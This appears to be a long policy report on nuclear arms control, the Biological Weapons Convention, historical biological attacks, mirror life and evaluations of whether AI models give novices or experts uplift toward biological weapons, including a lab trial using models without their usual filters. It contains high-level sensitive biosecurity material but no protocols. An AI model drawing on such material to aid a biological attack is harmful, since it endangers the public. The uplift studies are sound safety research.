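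The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when it is needed most, because hostile states will not give up weapons they may want to use. The record partly supports Gray. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf, 2026) points out that the agreements of the 1970s capped missile launchers but not warheads, and that large cuts in deployed warheads came when relations improved. But the 1970s agreements were still between enemies, and they limited missile defences that could have driven a faster build-up. A change of leader or domestic unrest can also create the uncertainty that makes rivals willing to agree, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

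### How New START worked and ended

New START took effect in 2011. The United States and Russia could each deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and could each have no more than 800 launchers, deployed or not. The limit on spare launchers made it harder to expand quickly. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, although some can carry many more. This is one reason an independent estimate of 1,770 deployed American warheads did not imply a violation.

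The two countries exchanged full accounts of their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. If a country had hidden extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles within a year, and an 88 per cent chance within two.

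New START largely avoided the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The country being inspected covered its warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. Satellites had already shown where the silos were, and inspectors saw submarines only in port.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same, but both said they would still respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit slightly at times in 2024. Without inspectors, the department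 relied on satellites and other intelligence. The limits seem to have held fairly well for three years after the exchange of data ended, perhaps because both countries had planned their new weapons around them.

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said it "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently gave no answer before the treaty expired. By August 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington had rejected the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side now has a formal way to check whether the other is doing so.

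Both could expand without building a single new missile, because many of their existing ones carry fewer warheads than they could.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more, over many months | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available in all, hundreds of them within days or weeks | Hundreds of weapons, fairly quickly |

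*Estimates from the Federation of American Scientists.*

Filling every available warhead slot could nearly double each country's deployed arsenal. Reopening the closed missile tubes on American submarines would add still more capacity. The Federation of American Scientists considers a near doubling very unlikely and expects smaller, gradual increases. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads, for example, is less useful for a limited strike.

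A future treaty might have to work without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that countries agree to let each other count silos, mobile launchers, submarine missile tubes and bombers by satellite. That would be easier to accept than foreign officers on a missile base, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so this method would verify a limit on launchers much better than a limit on warheads. An agreement might also require countries to move mobile launchers into the open at set times, which China would probably see as making them easier to target.

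### The three powers' positions and the Shenzhen declaration

The United States wants China included in any successor to New START. Russia refuses to separate arms control from its wider quarrel with the West. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said in June 2026 that Moscow had noticed American signals about possible talks, but that American policy towards Russia would have to change first, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. China argues that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations "for the time-being". It last held arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

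On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Putin and Trump in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their declaration contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also had no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

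The best sign from the Shenzhen summit may be that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he would give up 2,000. If he did, the United States would still have about 1,700 usable warheads, nearly three times as many as China. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, a much smaller request than a treaty.

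Little has happened since the summit. The day after it, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to Kommersant. On 25 November Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would continue the work but had no three-way consultations scheduled, Life.ru reported. Shortly before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had suggested a reasonable way to judge its success, which was whether the leaders committed to talks between experts and gave clear orders to start them. The leaders made that commitment, but there is no public sign that they gave the orders.

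### Hotlines and launch notices

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in June 1963, so that a leader could quickly explain an accident or a military movement. They used it in the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, when the United States explained what its fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. India and Pakistan have a line between their armies' operations chiefs, and a call on 10 May 2025 led to the ceasefire that day.

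A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have also worried that reliable crisis communications would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. This worry is a milder form of the stability-instability paradox. It may be justified for patrols in the South China Sea, but it is much less persuasive for false alarms, where neither side gains from the other's confusion. Respondents to the 2024 survey considered a network linking all nine nuclear powers one of the most useful measures.

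Advance notice of missile tests deals with false alarms more directly. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have told each other at least a day before they test a long-range ballistic missile, and that agreement did not expire with New START. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, and so do India and Pakistan for ballistic missiles. China notified the United States before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but the two countries have no standing agreement to give notice. Neither would give up much secrecy by signing one, since satellites can see test launches anyway.

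A launch notice does not help if it never reaches the radar crews, as happened with Norway's rocket in 1995. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers would share warning data. The centre might have caught such a mistake, but they never opened it. Countries also cannot give notice of an accidental launch, such as India's in 2022, so a hotline is the better tool in those cases.

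### What a state can do alone

A country can carry out a fail-safe review without another country's agreement. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and regular check on whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. An American commission did one in the early 1990s, and the Navy later put coded locks on its submarine missile systems, which had relied on procedures alone. Congress ordered another review in the defence act for 2022.

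NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to extend these reviews to AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it properly, but neither may be true of an AI system that changes with each update. A review team would need both AI developers and nuclear officers, because each group generally knows little about the other's field. The reviews would have to cover intelligence and planning software as well as launch systems.

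There is less to say against a review than against any other measure here. The main objection is that its results are secret, so it can't reassure rivals, and a government can ignore recommendations the public never sees. But a review that prevents one accidental launch benefits everyone, even if no one else knows about it.

Lowering alert levels would make a hasty launch physically impossible. A state could store warheads away from missiles, as China mostly does, or block the launch circuits in its silos so that crews would need hours to restore them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert and ordered the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons from abroad. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both acted without a treaty or inspections. Their exchange is the best evidence that one state's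 restraint can bring a quick response, although the Cold War was already ending and nobody could fully check what Russia later did.

Critics of taking nuclear weapons off alert argue that a crisis would set off a race to put them back on, and that the side that finished first might be tempted to strike. That danger is real for a country whose whole force is off alert, but much smaller if submarines at sea remain ready, because they could still retaliate. Alternatively, a president could keep the missiles ready but tell commanders to stop planning to launch them under attack. That change would be easier to reverse, but a rival could not see it.

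A no-first-use pledge is meant to reduce an enemy's fear of attack and so its reason to strike first. China has had one since its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 2024 it proposed a treaty in which the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. India's pledge makes an exception for biological and chemical attacks. The United States considered a pledge under Barack Obama and again under Joe Biden, but allies including Japan were worried and opposed it.

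A no-first-use pledge alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, but Warsaw Pact war plans made public after the Cold War included early nuclear strikes. American officials doubt that China would keep its pledge after a conventional attack on its missiles. Some American allies also have a serious objection to a U.S. pledge, because they rely on the threat of American first use to deter an invasion. A pledge is most believable from a state whose forces are poorly suited to striking first. The United States would therefore reassure Beijing more by giving up the ability to destroy most of China's silos than by making a declaration.

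Congress could limit the American president's power to start a nuclear war without limiting the power to retaliate. One bill, introduced several times, would require a declaration of war before any first use of nuclear weapons. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed a less strict rule, in which the defence secretary would confirm that a first-use order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. Such a rule would protect against an impulsive president better than hoping that an officer will delay the order.

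Speed is the usual argument for sole authority, but it matters mainly for retaliation, which neither proposal would restrict. A stronger objection is that an enemy might doubt threats made on behalf of allies if several people had to approve carrying them out. There is also a constitutional dispute over how far Congress can bind the commander-in-chief. Because a president can choose the officials who would have to agree, the two-official rule would restrain an erratic president more than a determined one.

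### The test ban

The 1963 treaty that moved nuclear tests underground reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. This ban makes it hard to develop a new type of warhead with confidence, especially for a state that has never tested a two-stage weapon. The treaty has not taken effect because 44 particular states must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, but only North Korea has openly tested this century.

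That restraint is now in doubt. In October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of secret tests, including one on 22 June 2020. China denies it. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year to discuss the allegations, according to Arms Control Today.

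The dispute illustrates the main objection to a test ban, that very small explosions are hard to detect. The network reliably detects explosions of about half a kiloton, and usually smaller ones, but a state could muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavity. The dispute is also an argument for bringing the treaty into force, because states could then demand an inspection of the suspected site. The United States cannot do that now, partly because it has not ratified the treaty itself.

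Even if China did cheat, a general return to testing would be a poor American response. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China has much more to learn from new ones. The United States can also act alone by continuing the testing moratorium it has observed since 1992.

### The nuclear ban treaty and the argument over deterrence

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, forbids its members to have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, counts 101 countries that have signed or joined. None of them has nuclear weapons. The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). Members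 also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

Abolitionists argue that deterrence has to work forever, while one failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. At the yearly rate implied by the experts' forecasts, 0.24 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophic nuclear war over 300 years would be about 51 per cent. Many of the dead could be in countries that were not involved in the conflict and had no say in the risk. Doctors' groups such as IPPNW, which addressed the conference, add that prevention is the only option because no health service could treat the casualties. Supporters of the ban hope to make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did for chemical weapons and landmines, and so make it politically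 harder to keep them.

Defenders of deterrence answer that abolition would bring back the danger of another world war fought with conventional weapons. They also argue that it would not remove nuclear weapons for good, because the knowledge of how to build them would survive. In a war between disarmed great powers, each would rush to build a bomb, and whichever succeeded first would have a brief monopoly and a reason to use it. Cheating would also matter far more, because ten hidden warheads could be decisive in a world that had no others, while they hardly affect the balance between countries that have thousands. A campaign that depends on public shame also puts more pressure on Britain or France than on North Korea.

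Much of the disagreement is about how many conventional wars nuclear weapons prevent. If a world war without them would kill 50 million people and a nuclear war 500 million, then at the experts' rate of nuclear war, nuclear weapons would have to prevent one such world war about every 40 years to save as many lives as they take. At the superforecasters' rate, one every 200 years would be enough. The world had two in the 31 years before 1945, and none on that scale between the great powers in the century before 1914, so it is unclear from history which requirement is realistic. Abolition would also have to be permanent to have its full benefit, and nobody has yet designed inspections that could guarantee that.

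Even sympathetic groups doubt that the ban can work by itself. The Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference, told members that the treaty had not put enough pressure on the nuclear powers. It urged them to press for a freeze on nuclear forces, new US-Russian talks, continued test moratoria and technical talks on the risks of AI. Supporters of deterrence could accept all of these, since none would take away a state's ability to retaliate. China would probably find the freeze hardest to accept, because it would lock in the American lead.

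## Why do biological weapons remain a threat after being banned?

Nearly every country has joined a treaty that bans biological weapons completely, the kind of ban abolitionists want for nuclear weapons. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member. A religious cult and, according to the FBI, an army scientist have also attacked civilians with germs since the ban took effect.

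### What the convention forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons, and many of its members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Its members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. They must also destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful purposes, and not pass them on.

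The convention bans any biological agent or toxin if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. This wording covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972, but it makes a violation depend on intent. Intent is hard to judge because vaccine factories grow dangerous germs in ordinary fermenters, and defence laboratories study possible weapons to protect against them. A laboratory can also destroy its cultures before anyone inspects it, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is large and leaves traces for years.

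In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had secretly built a small production plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn what an enemy could do. Officials considered this legal defensive work, but they would probably have called the same projects in Russia a violation of the ban.

### The Soviet programme

The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, partly because President Nixon's advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the BWC and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines as a cover for weapons work. At its peak, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials apparently believed the Americans were cheating too.

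In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the laboratory, but some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, directly downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson's team published these findings in 1994, and they remain the best public evidence of a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

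Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any foreigner had seen Russia's military laboratories.

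### How the inspection talks collapsed

Iraq gave governments another reason to want inspections. It denied having made biological weapons, but UN inspectors found that it had imported far more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made the weapons. By then the inspectors had worked for four years in a defeated country, with powers that no state would accept voluntarily.

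In 1995 BWC members began negotiating a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of them, and members could have demanded an investigation of a suspected violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would not catch cheats but would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this dilemma, in which inspections reveal either too little or too much. Other countries also had objections, and Iran and several others wanted looser export controls in return. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their review conference for a year.

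American doubts about inspections had some basis. Suppose 10 of 5,000 laboratories are secretly making weapons, and inspectors suspect 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. They would then suspect about 108 laboratories, of which only eight would be guilty. But inspections can deter cheating without being conclusive. A laboratory with a 10 per cent chance of exposure at each visit would have an 88 per cent chance of being exposed over 20 visits, if the chances were independent. The real figure would be lower, because a well-rehearsed cover story might work every time.

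Without the protocol, members rely on annual declarations that nobody verifies. More than 110 of the 186 members submitted one for 2024. The convention now has 189 members but still no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Its support unit has a handful of staff, compared with about 500 at the chemical weapons inspectorate.

### American findings on four states

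The U.S. State Department publishes its own judgements of who is complying with arms control treaties. The latest available is its *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* (2025), which covers 2024.

| State | American finding | Official reply | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme | Denies it and accuses the United States and Ukraine of weapons work | Strong for the Soviet period, moderate for today |
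| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | Denies it | Weak |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s, and its toxin research now raises concerns | Says it fully complies | Limited for the past, weak for today |
| Iran | Still intends to do offensive research, and its activities raise concerns | Denies it and says it rejects all weapons of mass destruction | Weak |

*Findings from the U.S. State Department. The last column considers only evidence that outsiders can examine.*

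The case against Russia is the best supported. The State Department judges that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme. It points to multi-million-dollar renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed viruses as weapons, and to Russian laws that make it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites. This justifies strong suspicion, but a government could also renovate a virus laboratory for defence. No public evidence shows that Russia has biological weapons today.

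The finding on North Korea is equally firm, but the published evidence is mostly about what the country could do, such as edit genes and grow bacteria. North Korea has not filed a declaration since 1990. In 2015, after an American analyst suggested that a pesticide factory could produce anthrax, North Korea invited the entire US Congress to visit the factory.

The State Department is more cautious about China and Iran. It thinks China made biological weapons in Beijing and Lingbao before joining the BWC in 1984, and complains that China has never declared either site. Its current concern is Chinese military research on marine toxins, which could have medical uses. According to a State Department account in The Washington Times (2021), China missed a 2020 video meeting about American concerns, citing technical problems. The Washington Times (2022) reported that China refused to meet in 2021.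 The department acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish permitted from forbidden research in Iran, and that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department's 2020 report for offering little evidence. Classified evidence may be stronger, but intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overstated weapons programmes in the past. Western agencies badly underestimated the Soviet programme until Pasechnik defected. In 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories, a claim that came mainly from one defector who had made it up.

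Russia also accuses other countries of breaking the BWC. In 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, the first formal complaint to the council under the convention. Only China voted with Russia. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence released documents on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. The Russian general Alexei Rtishchev called the documents further proof that Ukraine had broken the convention, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. Many countries run laboratories that study dangerous germs to prevent outbreaks, so funding them is not evidence of a weapons programme.

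A recent death in Siberia shows how little outsiders can check. In October 2026 a worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia. Russia said that her illness was unrelated to her work and that it had found no plague, but it quarantined about 200 of her contacts. The World Health Organization (WHO) said it lacked the information to assess the risk, according to ABC News' *WHO officials say unclear how Russia plague lab worker died* (2026). A biodefence expert cited in Young's *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (2026) said that Russia's anti-plague institutes have helped to prevent outbreaks but also supported Soviet weapons programmes. No public evidence suggests that the worker who died was working on weapons.

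### How many people could a biological attack kill?

The number of deaths depends above all on whether the disease spreads between people. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people, and each patient infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out after about 1,000/(1 − R) infections in total. If R is above 1, the outbreak grows until people change their behaviour, become immune or run out of contacts.

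| People each patient infects (R) | Total infections |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 2 | About 80% of the population |

*The last row assumes that nobody starts out immune and nobody takes precautions.*

The 1918 influenza killed roughly 50 million people, almost 3 per cent of humanity. The same share of today's population would be about 230 million, compared with the 360 million who would die directly in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. The WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones. In the fourteenth century the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans, who had no antibiotics and did not know how it spread.

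Natural pandemics show that losses on this scale are possible, but not how likely anyone is to cause them deliberately. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered germ would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist gave 3 per cent. The corresponding figures for nuclear war were 4 and 8 per cent.

A contagious weapon also endangers the country that uses it. Infected travellers would carry the disease home within days, and the germ could change as it spread. A government could vaccinate its own people first, but vaccinating tens of millions would be hard to hide. Even diseases that spread less easily have harmed their users. Japan attacked Chinese towns with plague and cholera during the Second World War. A captured Japanese soldier told American interrogators that one of these campaigns, in 1942,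 had killed more than 1,700 Japanese troops.

A contagious weapon could infect the attacker's own people, which gives most governments a good reason to avoid such weapons, but this danger did not stop the Soviet Union from producing smallpox as a weapon. Its planners may have relied on distance and vaccination to protect their population, at a time when few Soviet citizens travelled abroad. The danger would matter even less to a group that wanted to end the world.

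### Why threats of retaliation work less well

Satellites can show where a missile came from, but a deliberate outbreak may look natural for weeks or forever. For a biological attack, the chance of retaliation, p in the earlier formula for deterrence, is the chance that investigators recognise the attack, multiplied by the chance that they then identify the attacker and the chance that the victim then retaliates. If these chances are 50, 40 and 40 per cent, p is 8 per cent. That is too low to deter an attacker who would lose ten times what it hoped to gain, since deterring it would take a p of just over 9 per cent.

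If a state would lose a thousand times as much from retaliation as it would gain from a biological attack, even a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation should deter it. Iraq may have been deterred in this way during the 1991 Gulf War. It had bombs and missiles loaded with biological agents but did not use them, after the United States had warned of severe consequences. Iraqi leaders may also have had practical reasons for holding back, so the case is only suggestive.

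Investigators have often been slow to identify even small attacks. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars in Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. Health officials suspected poor hygiene among kitchen staff. They learned that the contamination was deliberate only a year later, after the cult had split and its leader had accused some of its members.

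The anthrax letters of 2001 were obviously deliberate, but the investigation took nearly seven years. The letters, sent to news organisations and two US senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill. Some officials at first suspected Iraq, and retaliating against it would have punished the wrong party. The FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory in Maryland, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores had come from.

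A threat of retaliation would not have deterred the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had no country to lose and believed an apocalypse was coming. The cult, which had also sought nuclear weapons, tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people in and around Tokyo with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died, and the police did not realise the attacks had happened until after the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. Police could, however, have arrested the leaders much earlier.

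### Does a lack of skill keep attackers out?

Aum had money, trained scientists and several years to work, and it still failed to produce an effective biological weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such failures are normal, because biological work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Even the Soviet programme struggled to move production between sites using written instructions, and had to send experienced staff. Secrecy makes this worse by keeping specialists from talking to each other. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examines how American scientists made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. She found that the work had depended on laboratory skills that even other specialists struggled to reproduce, although many commentators thought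 that anyone could now make the virus.

The evidence is good for the cases these books examine, but most of those are from the twentieth century. Companies now do, for a fee, many tasks that once took a specialist months, and far more people have the relevant training. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt an extinct relative of the smallpox virus for about $100,000. Their success shows that a small team of experienced virologists can now do work that once seemed to need a large programme, though it does not show that a beginner could do it.

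The tacit-knowledge argument is also weakest against insiders. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker had decades of practice, legal access to anthrax and a well-equipped laboratory. If 100,000 people had the skills for a serious attack and one in a million of them tried each year, there would be an average of one attempt every ten years. If a million people had the skills, there would be one a year. Most attempts would probably fail, but one success with a contagious disease could matter more than all the failures. One of the main questions about AI's effect on biological risk is now whether it can replace some of this hands-on experience.

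### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural life almost always uses left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

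In December 2024 an international group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against ever creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The scientists could not rule out that it would act "as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including people, as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

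Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it might starve. But according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, a population with no predators might still grow on the fairly scarce nutrients that have no handedness, and scientists could engineer it to use others. The warning relies on reasoning from separate mirror molecules, because the only complete test would be to create the organism. The probability of disaster is therefore very uncertain, but the possibility is still a good reason not to create one.

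The warning has had an unusually quick effect. Some of the scientists who issued it had worked towards mirror life and gave it up. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund such work, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a first step towards regulation. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make a living mirror microbe, but they disagreed about how to handle earlier research, since mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines.

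Voluntary restraint may not last. The researchers who issued the warning think nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, but *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated a mirror cell as their goal. It also warns that a government might want mirror bacteria because it mistakenly believes it could control them as a weapon. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Nuclear rivals usually do the opposite, but the promise makes sense here because a second mirror organism would offer no protection against the first. The BWC covers biological agents of any origin, so it already forbids a mirror weapon, but it does not forbid making a mirror bacterium for peaceful research, which could do the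 same damage if it escaped.

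## Does AI make biological attack easier?

AI makes some of the work behind a biological attack easier, mainly the reading, planning and troubleshooting. The evidence is strongest for trained scientists, who save time by using AI, and weaker for novices. In the largest public laboratory trial, novices who used AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish the work than those who had only the internet. That result may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

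### Two kinds of AI and three kinds of user

Large language models answer questions, draft plans and suggest why an experiment failed. Biological design models are narrower tools, trained on protein or genome sequences, that propose new sequences or predict what a given sequence will do.

| User | Gain from language models | Gain from biological design models |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Explanations and plans, but a novice may not notice mistakes | Little, without the skill to make and test a design |
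| Trained scientist | Time saved, and help in neighbouring fields | Fewer candidates to test |
| State programme | Faster work by experts it already employs | Probably the most, because it can afford to build and test many designs |

Scientists can do more with a language model's answers than novices can, although novices have the most to learn from them. Much of the public debate is about novices because there are so many of them. If AI helps experts more, the main danger is a skilled insider or a government, which leaves far fewer people and organizations to monitor.

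### Knowledge tests

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025, measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Many questions include an image, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic, another AI company, reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model scored 57 per cent. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent that September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

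The experts got 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions without images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the images do not explain their low scores. The questions are very hard. But these scores are weak evidence of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm from using AI, because nobody uses the AI during the test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who could use only the internet, and the novices with language models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.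 This is good evidence that AI helps beginners to answer difficult biology questions, but the study did not test laboratory work, such as growing cells or handling samples.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did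 not know who had used AI.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks: researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Completed the three central tasks: outside forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the three central tasks: actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who completed the study | 62.5% | 79.7% |

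*Figures from Hong and colleagues. The forecast came from specialists and superforecasters.*

Only nine people completed the three central tasks, five with the internet alone and four with AI. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

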